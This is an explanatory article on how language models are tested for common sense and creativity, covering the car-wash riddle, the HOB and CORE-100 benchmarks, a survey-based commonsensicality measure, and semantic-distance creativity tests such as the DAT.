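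In all seven models, the score for the car wash fell with distance along much the same curve as the score for coffee, but was lower (the correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in each model). If the hidden requirement alone determined the answer, the car wash score would be equally negative at 10 metres and at 100 kilometres.

Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, is typical. At 10 metres it scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The requirement lowered the score, but +4.9 still means the model gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". It still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away, and first favoured driving at 2 kilometres, compared with 5 kilometres for coffee. Like bad weather, the requirement acted as one more reason to drive that a short enough walk could outweigh.

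GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the only one of the seven to favour driving to the car wash in all six wordings of the question. But the requirement moved its score by 2.5 on average, slightly less than the 2.9 for Qwen3-32B. It got the answer right because it barely favoured walking in the first place, scoring only +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. The car wash results alone would have suggested that only this model understood the requirement.

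These measurements capture a model's first inclination, because the models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning that might have led to a better choice. Li and colleagues make no claim about the computation inside the models. A sloping curve doesn't always lead to bad advice. When the researchers varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase, the curves again had similar shapes, but the requirement lowered them so far that four of the six models tested were right at every distance.

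### From one riddle to 500 prompts

To find out how common the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts in which a tempting shortcut competes with an unstated requirement. They tested 14 models, ten times on each prompt. On the 142 basic questions where the requirement applied, the models averaged 84.2%, but the average hides large differences between kinds of requirement:

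| Hidden requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The method must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% |

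So the viral question came from the hardest group. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had favoured driving in the distance experiment, had the lowest average of all 14 models and got 31.7% of the presence questions right. Accuracy also fell as the misleading cue got stronger. In 19 scenarios that came in three strengths, it was 84.3% with a weak cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one, such as a very short distance.

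HOB also contains versions without the requirement, and most models did worse on these. The drop looks like the habit of choosing the cautious option, but the paired versions differed by about ten words on average, so something else in the wording could have caused it. Li and colleagues checked 100 of the pairs, and only four came close enough to changing just one fact.

### CORE-100

Their third test, CORE-100, fixes this. It has 100 scenarios, chosen from 141 candidates. Each scenario has two versions that differ in length by at most two words. A different group of five people judged each version of a candidate scenario, so nobody saw two versions of the same one. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version, and if two other people compared the versions side by side and agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers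 set the selection rule before they ran any model.

In July 2026 they put the questions to ten models, seven times each:

| Model | Cautious when the requirement applies (p_A) | Cautious when it doesn't (p_R) | Selectivity (S) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| *Human raters* | *0.96* | *0.10* | *0.867* | *0.933* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
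| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

All ten models applied requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so an ordinary test would have overstated how well every model did and ranked them differently. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect record in Opper's test, also never missed a requirement in CORE-100. It came fourth, however, because it stayed cautious in 19 of the 100 scenarios where it had no reason to.

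Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human reference of 0.867, and the margin was small. Its true selectivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.92, so it is safer to call it level with the human raters. The human figure is also somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the same ratings they had used to exclude scenarios on which people disagreed. A new group of raters would probably score a little lower.

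Selectivity weights the two kinds of error equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, whereas walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty. A user who cares mainly about getting things done might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1, despite Opus's lower selectivity. But the ordinary score doesn't show that Opus worked out in each case whether the requirement applied.

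The ten models again did worst on presence scenarios. When the requirement applied, they together chose correctly 73% of the time on these scenarios and at least 92% of the time on every other kind. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they chose "drive" in only 46% of samples on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on presence scenarios, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time.

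The viral question may have been in some of these models' training data. Pairing it with an altered version gives some protection, since a model that had only learned to answer "drive" would lose marks on the altered version.

### Fixes that fade under paired scoring

Li and colleagues tested whether telling four models to think harder would make them more selective. They tried three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, or break the goal into the steps and resources it needs. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable gain. Breaking down the goal raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1, which was already among the most selective models, by 0.04.

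Instructing GPT-5.4 to list the conditions had raised the share of HOB prompts it got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction barely changed its accuracy when a requirement applied and made it more cautious when none applied, so its selectivity fell by 0.04.

An overall score can mislead. With the same instruction, Llama 4 Scout's HOB total rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions where a hidden requirement applied, which the instruction was supposed to help with. This doesn't explain GPT-5.4's result, because that model improved on both kinds of HOB question. The two tests differ in format, marking and how their pairs were constructed, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference matters. They also tried only one wording of each instruction, so another wording may work better.

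A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable and to check whether the answer would still work. This backfired, and DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious option far more often when it had no reason to. Its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53. An ordinary test would have missed this, because the model's accuracy on the questions with a real requirement barely changed.

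AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers, can make the same mistake as the models they grade. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100. When they told it the hidden requirement from the original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered version as wrong. With neutral instructions, it graded all 480 correctly.

### BrainBench and SimpleBench

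Other collections of trick questions cover more kinds of trap but don't pair their questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), published in March, has 100 questions sorted into 20 kinds of trap. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock where a boat is due for repair. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.3%, using extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions like the one about the boat were among the two hardest kinds, averaging 40%, while the easiest, about exponential growth, averaged 95%. Extended thinking added only about three points overall.

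Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but didn't test any people, and some of the intended answers are debatable. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. The intended answer is to call, but anyone with a mobile phone might sensibly google it. On three of the 100 questions, no model ever gave the correct answer, and without human results we can't tell whether the models failed or the questions were flawed.

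The results for individual traps are also shaky. Tang says that each model answered every question ten times, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply only three times. At three answers per question, a trap with five questions gets 15 answers per model, so a single answer changes the score by 6.7 points.

SimpleBench has a small human baseline. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some of them deliberate tricks. Each question has six options, so random guessing scores about 17%. A model's score is its average over five runs. The standard prompt tells models to "always pick the most realistic answer", which is a mild warning against being too literal.

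The baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people, and for a long time no model came near it. On the November 2025 leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, GPT-4o scored 17.8%. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the wrong options attracted it. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 76.4%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 81.9%, according to Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter.

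By September, models seem to have overtaken the nine people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. These are the newest scores available, but Tabbit marks them as unverified. The introduction on SimpleBench's own page mentions only Claude Fable's earlier score of 81.9%, which is below the human baseline.

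Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points over the human average could be due to chance. Each of the nine people answered 25 questions, according to Tabbit, and with only 225 answers in all, chance alone could move the human average by about five points either way. All nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. SimpleBench no longer shows that people are better than models at this kind of question, but it doesn't show that models are better either.

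Average scores also hide the inconsistency that Opper found by asking ten times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google released in late November, measured this inconsistency with 544 very easy prompts in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted only if the model succeeded consistently across its variants and repeated attempts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. However, 73% of all the wrong answers involved reading images, and only 16 of the prompts were about common sense and everyday physics, so the exam is better evidence that models read images unreliably than that they lack common sense.

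### A gap in understanding, or an odd question?

There is a decent case that the car wash question is simply a bad one. It never says where the car is. People who ask whether to walk or drive normally have a real choice, so a cooperative listener may assume that walking would work, perhaps because the car is already there or because the person only wants to book a slot. More than a quarter of Rapidata's 10,000 respondents chose "walk". The question also seems to have failed the entry requirements for CORE-100. Among the candidates that Li and colleagues rejected after a rewrite is one labelled A1-001, which is the car wash question's label in HOB. (They don't record which version of it caused the trouble.)

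Odd wording can't explain everything, though. When models chose "walk", their explanations were generally about fuel and exercise, not the possibility that the car was already there. The failure also carried over to the presence scenarios in CORE-100, where GPT-5.4 got more than half of its samples wrong even though at least four out of five people had agreed on the answer.

The models didn't necessarily lack the knowledge. Li and colleagues also added a clause that stated the requirement outright, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An equally long clause about the couch's light grey cover made almost no difference. So the models could use the fact when it was stated but often failed to supply it themselves, which is Bar-Hillel's old problem of picking out the relevant facts.

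So "a gap in understanding" fairly describes many models from early 2026, if understanding includes noticing what matters. It doesn't fit the strongest models, which by July rarely missed a requirement and more often inferred one that wasn't there. Opper published no reasons for the answers of the people who chose "walk", so they may have forgotten about the car or pictured it somewhere else.

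## Common sense measured as agreement with other people

Every test described so far has an answer key, so somebody had to decide which answers count as common sense. The sociologist Duncan Watts and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania doubt that anyone can decide this, because people disagree about what is obvious. They instead survey people and score a model on whether it shares the majority's opinions and whether it can predict them.

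### The trouble with answer keys

Several teams have audited benchmarks by having new people answer the questions. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks and gave them to 117 people, whose answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions, 68% for Social IQA and 45% for a test of whether remarks are supportive. In that test, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is marked unsupportive in the answer key, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. The researchers chose benchmarks on subjective matters such as morality and humour, so agreement would presumably be higher for questions about plain facts.

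Agreement also depends on how people give their answers. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) studied 250 questions from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, a similar test of general everyday knowledge. When people rated each answer without seeing the others, the highest-rated answer differed from the official one in 22.4% of the questions. When people picked one answer from the full set, the majority choice matched the official answer more than 87% of the time.

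Most of the official answers are the best of the options, but the best option may not be much better than the rest. In one Social IQA question, Ash retakes a failed test and redeems himself. On average, people rated the plausibility of his feeling proud at 4.8 out of 5, relieved at 4.2 and accomplished at 3.6. "Proud" is not the official answer, so a model that chooses it loses a mark without having shown any lack of common sense.

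Disagreements like this can change a benchmark's results. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) found that variation between the people who label the questions shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, cite audits in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the official benchmark answers. Better labelling could fix some of these discrepancies, but the researchers argue that people can also genuinely disagree about what is self-evident, in which case relabelling cannot produce a correct answer key. In their view, a high score shows only that a model resembles the person who designed the benchmark.

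### Asking people what other people think

People often define common sense as what all sensible people know. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from Watts's research group CSSLab, points out that this definition is circular, because we recognise sensible people by their common sense. An alternative comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who in 1975 described common sense as a cultural system, a set of beliefs that the members of a community uphold together. On this view, common sense can differ between communities, and researchers can identify a community's common sense by asking its members.

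Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, did this with 4,407 short statements and 2,046 people. The statements came from news reports, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two collections of everyday knowledge built for AI, and online participants. They range from "A ball is round" to "Justice without force is powerless, force without justice is tyrannical". Each person saw 50 of them at random, so each statement received about 23 ratings. For every statement, people answered two questions:

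- Do you agree with this statement?
- Do you think most people would agree with it?

The majority view of a statement is whatever at least half of its raters answered to the question about their own opinion. Each person then gets three scores:

- Consensus (C) is the share of statements on which the person's own opinion matches the majority view.
- Awareness (A) is the share of statements on which the person correctly predicts the majority view.
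- Commonsensicality is the geometric mean of the two, √(C × A).

Suppose Maria shares the majority view on 40 of her 50 statements and predicts it correctly on 45. Her consensus is 0.80, her awareness is 0.90, and her commonsensicality is √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85. Someone who always shared the majority view but predicted it only half the time would score √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71.

A respondent can get one of the two questions right and the other wrong. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, so it lost a point for consensus and gained one for awareness. The nine people who disagreed also lost a point for consensus, though it seems reasonable to doubt an aphorism.

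CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* reports that people agreed most about plain, factual statements about the physical world, and that race and political leaning made surprisingly little difference to what they considered common sense. People predicted each other's opinions almost perfectly on technical topics but overestimated how many others would agree with religious statements.

Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of statements. Most of the groups they found were small or agreed on few statements. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own". But nobody rated more than 50 of the 4,407 statements, so the finding about groups depends on a trained model's predictions of the missing answers. The individual scores suggest more agreement. The median participant's commonsensicality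 was 79.4%, so a typical person agreed with the majority, and knew what most people thought, about four times out of five.

### Thirty-five models take the survey

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions about all 4,407 statements and scored the models the same way. To compare a model with a person, they used only the 50 statements that person had rated. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third.

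| Model | Released | Consensus (%) | Awareness (%) | Commonsensicality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 (2024 version) | April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| *Median participant* | | | | *79.4* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
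| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| OLMo-7B | February 2024 | 74.3 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | July 2023 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 |

The percentiles make modest differences look large. GPT-5 is less than four points below the median participant, and the best model is less than three points above it.

Some small open models did as well as much larger ones. Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, narrowly beat Falcon-180B, which is 16 times its size. Within a family of models, though, a tenfold increase in size went with an average gain of 8.6 points.

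The scores were not significantly correlated with which chatbots people prefer. On the website LMArena, users put a question to two randomly chosen models and pick the better answer. Across the 24 models with an LMArena rating, the correlation between rating and commonsensicality was 0.22. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.57, so a moderate link is still possible. Users also have many reasons to prefer a chatbot besides its common sense.

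A comparison with OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary facts such as what a magnet attracts, is more worrying. GPT-4o scored 96.6% on it and OLMo-7B 22.2%, slightly worse than guessing, yet their commonsensicality scores differ by only 2.5 points. (OLMo-7B may have failed partly because it had to answer OpenBookQA questions with a letter.) One possible explanation is that a model can do well on the survey by tending to answer "yes". If it answered "yes" to everything, its score would equal the share of statements that most people accept, which could be high in a list with so many truisms.

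### One model as a whole population

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model can stand in for a population, as some social scientists hope. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they treated it as a crowd in which 90% of people say yes. They then scored each statement by how much the crowd agreed about it.

A statement's consensus measures how close the crowd is to unanimity. If a share d of the crowd agrees with the statement, consensus is 2 × |d − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. Awareness is the share of the crowd that correctly predicts the majority view. The statement's commonsensicality is again the geometric mean of consensus and awareness.

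Of 22 people, 19 agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country" and 21 expected most others to agree. Consensus is therefore 2 × (0.86 − 0.5), or about 0.73, and awareness is 21/22, or about 0.95. The statement's commonsense score is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%. In the crowd simulated by GPT-3.5, 95% agreed but only 40% expected most others to agree, so the score is √(0.90 × 0.40), or 60%.

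Across all the statements, the best models' scores had a correlation of up to 0.43 with the human scores, while GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.13. People are not perfectly consistent either. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves, the two halves' scores had an average correlation of 0.60. If anything, this comparison favors the models, because the researchers measured the models' scores against scores from all the participants, which are less noisy than scores from half of them.

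Many models did badly because they gave one answer nearly all the probability, so their simulated crowds were almost unanimous about statements that divide real people. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this comes from training models to follow instructions and give answers people like, since that training rewards settling on a single response. A model could therefore give the majority answer for every statement and still be a poor substitute for a survey.

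### Is agreeing with the majority common sense?

Measuring common sense by agreement can penalize a model for being right when most people are wrong. If most people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that rejects the claim loses a point for consensus, although it can still earn one for awareness by predicting that most people believe it. Nguyen and colleagues accept this by design, since their method counts a claim as true if people say it is. Whether AI should share human errors depends on its purpose, and Ying and colleagues see no clear general answer. Copying people's mistakes would be counterproductive in mathematics but useful in a system meant to simulate people.

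Awareness seems the more useful of the two scores for an assistant, which needs to know what people take for granted but doesn't have to believe it. Some models rank differently on the two scores. GPT-5, for example, ranked 25th of the 35 for consensus but 11th for awareness.

Popular errors probably don't explain most of the lost points, though. In the supplement to their study, Nguyen and colleagues show GPT-4o sometimes rejecting "People open a window when they feel hot" because some people use a fan or air conditioning instead. Most readers would read the sentence as describing what people often do, so this looks like a real lapse of common sense, or at least a very literal reading. Other disagreements reveal little about common sense, since nearly two thirds of the statements are opinions, and one from a campaign email, "We should sign up for the mailing list", is hard to judge without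 knowing which list.

The results also depend heavily on the instructions. Nguyen and colleagues wondered whether models were trying to please the user, so they told three of them that they were independent participants in an academic survey and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear. GPT-4o rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, from below the human median to above it, and the 2024 version of GPT-4 rose from 80.6% to 82.1%. GPT-3.5 fell from 76.8% to 63.7%. The finding that 25 models fall below the median is therefore not very secure, since a short instruction can move a model across it.

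A participant's own answers help determine the majority view, which gives people an advantage over the models. When Nguyen and colleagues added each model's vote to the count, the ranking of the models barely changed. But each statement had only about 23 ratings, so a few different answers could reverse some majorities. If two of the 12 people who agreed with the statement about showing up had disagreed, Claude 3 Opus would have gained a point for consensus and lost one for awareness.

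All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and nearly all lived in the United States. Their average age was 44, and about half were Democrats and a quarter Republicans. Nguyen and colleagues reply that "humans" in their study means this group, and that others can repeat the survey with any population. That is a fair answer if common sense is specific to a community, but a model that scores below the median for this group might score above the median for another.

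The survey also covers only what a model accepts as true, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. A model could agree that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean and still advise the car's owner to walk there.

Most of the 35 models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, GPT-5, is well behind the frontier of late 2026. But more capable models may not score higher. GPT-5 is far more capable than the 2024 version of GPT-4 but scored about five points lower.

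## Tests of divergent thinking given to people and machines

Tests of creativity tend to reward answers that few people would think of, unlike surveys of common sense, which reward the answer most people would give. The best-known creativity tests measure divergent thinking, or producing many different answers to an open question. This is only one part of creativity, which also requires recognising which answers are good. Psychologists have tested divergent thinking for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed their tests.

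### From bricks to unrelated nouns

In the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), people list as many uses as they can for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick, for which building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Psychologists usually assess fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the number of different kinds of idea), elaboration (the amount of detail) and originality. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a longer battery of tasks, use the same four dimensions.

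Chatbots did well on these tests early on. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) gave the AUT to three chatbots and 256 people. The chatbots did better on average, partly because some of the human ideas were poor, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people and found its answers more original, even after allowing for the number of ideas. In another study, GPT-4 scored in the top 1% for originality and fluency on the Torrance tests.

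These scores are hard to interpret. A program can list uses for a brick indefinitely, so its fluency score means little. Originality scores usually depend on human raters' opinions. The AUT also uses only a handful of familiar objects, so good answers may be in the training data.

In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021, people write down ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A computer then measures how far apart the words are in meaning, so the test doesn't need human raters.

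The computer can do this because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. The standard method, GloVe, counts how often words occur near each other in an enormous collection of web text. It then condenses the counts into 300 numbers for each word, called an embedding. "Cat" and "dog" get similar numbers because people write similar things about them.

Each set of 300 numbers defines an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. The cosine similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The semantic distance between the words is 1 minus this similarity, and the DAT score is the average distance over all pairs, multiplied by 100:

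DAT score = 100 × average of (1 − cosine similarity)

Suppose someone writes three words, "cat", "dog" and "invoice", and the distance is 0.20 between "cat" and "dog", 0.94 between "cat" and "invoice", and 0.90 between "dog" and "invoice". The average is (0.20 + 0.94 + 0.90)/3 = 0.68, which is multiplied by 100 to give a score of 68. If "glacier" replaces "dog", at a distance of 0.88 from "cat" and 0.91 from "invoice", the average rises to (0.94 + 0.88 + 0.91)/3 = 0.91 and the score to 91. The real test uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs, and most scores fall between 50 and 100.

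The standard definition of creativity requires both originality and usefulness. The DAT measures only originality, because a list of unrelated words doesn't have to be useful. In a related word-association task, *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2021) found that semantic distance correlated almost perfectly with people's ratings of novelty but only moderately with their ratings of creativity.

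Even for people, the evidence that the DAT predicts creative achievement is weak. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) describe an indirect link through the AUT. DAT scores correlate with AUT scores at 0.32 to 0.51. Some studies report fairly strong links between AUT scores and real achievements, but two meta-analyses found a correlation of only about 0.17 to 0.22 with self-reported creative achievements.

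### One hundred thousand people and nine chatbots

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It uses the DAT scores of 100,000 people, split evenly between men and women and across five age groups. About 80% lived in the United States. Nine language models each took the test 500 times, in a new conversation each time.

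GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the average person, Google's Gemini Pro scored about the same, and the other seven models scored lower. GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse than the earlier GPT-4, so newer models weren't always better. Every model scored higher with the DAT instructions than when simply asked for ten words, so the models were at least responding to the request for different words.

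The researchers then added other models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the most creative half of the people. Olson, a co-author, said of the models in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "there's a big chunk of people that can outperform them".

The models fell short of the average of the top half, but not of everyone in it. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words, its average rose to 85.6. That was higher than 72% of the human scores, including more than two fifths of those in the top half. The comparison also favours people, because the researchers selected the best human lists by their scores on this same test but averaged all of each model's lists.

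The gap may also have closed since then. In Schapiro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 averaged 91.7. The 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' data averaged 80.9, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top half would average about 86, the top quarter about 89 and the top tenth about 92. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.4 scores higher than all but the most creative people. But its instructions, unlike Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues', didn't forbid technical terms, and the word it gave most often, "quasar", is one.

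Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, and found that DAT scores rose with model size, but with diminishing returns. They had to estimate the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the pattern held when they excluded those models.

### Poems and stories

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also had three of the models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, write haikus, film synopses and very short stories. They compared the haikus and synopses with human ones from two websites, but had no human stories to compare. They scored each text with a DAT-related method that measures the distance between its words, taking the surrounding sentences into account.

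GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all three kinds of writing, and people scored higher than the models on both kinds for which there were human texts. The human texts weren't necessarily better. The human haikus seem to have strayed further from nature, the traditional subject of haiku, which would raise their scores. The people who wrote them were also probably more practised than the average person who took the DAT. On a different measure, based on how little a text repeats itself, people again scored higher on haikus, but the models scored higher on synopses.

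### Does the score mean the same for a machine?

A short program can beat both people and language models at the DAT. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds whichever noun is least similar, on average, to those it has already chosen. It scored 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the average language model and 78.4 for the average person. (The first two figures are averages over three ways of measuring distance, while the human figure uses only GloVe.)

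Even a program that picked nouns from a dictionary at random would probably do fairly well, because two random nouns are rarely closely related. People can't easily pick words at random because they tend to think of "fork" after "spoon", a habit the program doesn't have. Resisting that habit may well be part of what makes someone creative.

This shows that a high score is possible without creativity, but not that language models get their scores this way. The word-picking program can look up the distances used for scoring, while a language model has to produce its list without them. Schapiro and colleagues therefore checked whether DAT scores predict how well models do at other creative work.

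They tested 55 models and compared their DAT scores with seven outside measures. Like Gevers and Daelemans with the commonsense benchmarks, they then removed the effect of general ability, measured here by MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and checked whether the DAT predicted what was left over. This time some of the correlations remained significant:

| Outside measure | What it covers | Correlation with the DAT | After removing general ability |
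|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Creative writing, by users' votes | 0.49* | 0.39* |
| EQ-Bench | Creative writing, by an AI judge | 0.76* | 0.53* |
| Mazur | Short stories, by several AI judges | 0.61* | 0.68* |
| Kombine | Combining unrelated concepts | 0.69* | 0.32 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Research ideas from one keyword | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Hivemind | Variety among repeated answers | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| NoveltyBench | Variety and quality of repeated answers | 0.06 | 0.08 |

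*An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.*

The adjustment is demanding because Arena scores have a correlation of 0.87 with general ability. Even a test that predicted Arena scores perfectly would have a correlation of only √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49, with the part of those scores that general ability does not explain.

So DAT scores do give some information about how well models write, beyond their general capability, but the result is less solid than the table suggests. The figures average three distance measures. With GloVe alone, the standard method, only the Mazur correlation remains significant after the adjustment. Most of the outside measures covered only 20 to 35 of the models, so the study could easily have missed weaker correlations. Two of the three writing measures also rely on AI judges, whose ratings may differ from those of human readers.

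The Remote Associates Test, another borrowed test, fared worse. Test-takers must find one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Scores predicted creative writing before the adjustment, but there was no significant correlation afterwards, so the test seems to measure mostly general ability in language models.

Adding a usefulness requirement to the DAT didn't make it a good general test either. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) present a version in which all ten nouns must also relate to a cue word, such as "rock". They found that smaller models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones favoured appropriate words over novel ones. Schapiro and colleagues found that this version predicted none of their seven outside measures. Once they controlled for general ability, no test predicted more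 than one kind of creative work, which fits poorly with the idea of a single general creative ability.

### Original once, common a million times

None of the tests that Schapiro and colleagues tried significantly predicted whether a model gives varied answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. Even the DAT, which asks for different words, did not predict this, because it scores each list separately. A list gets the same score whether the model gives it once or every time.

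GPT-5.4, which had the highest DAT score of the 55 models, put "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in all 40. At the highest temperature setting, "quasar" appeared in all 40 lists. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, the most common word among people was "car", which appeared in only 1.4% of their lists.

If a million people each asked GPT-5.4 for a list, about 975,000 of the lists would include "quasar", though the word looks original to anyone who sees only one list. Any two of the million lists would both include it about 95% of the time (0.975 × 0.975), whereas two people writing their own lists would both choose "car" about once in 5,000 pairs. The same could happen with names for a bakery or themes for a party, with many people getting the same suggestion even though it is new to each of them.

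The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may partly explain why models repeat the same words. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this training. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Mistral 7B went from 351 different words to 15, and afterwards included "apple" in every list.

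### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same problem in ordinary requests. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and selected 100, including one for a motto and one for a description of phone cases. They tested more than 70 models, reporting detailed results for 25. Each model answered every request 50 times. They then computed an embedding for each whole answer and measured the cosine similarity between answers, so a *higher* number here means less variety.

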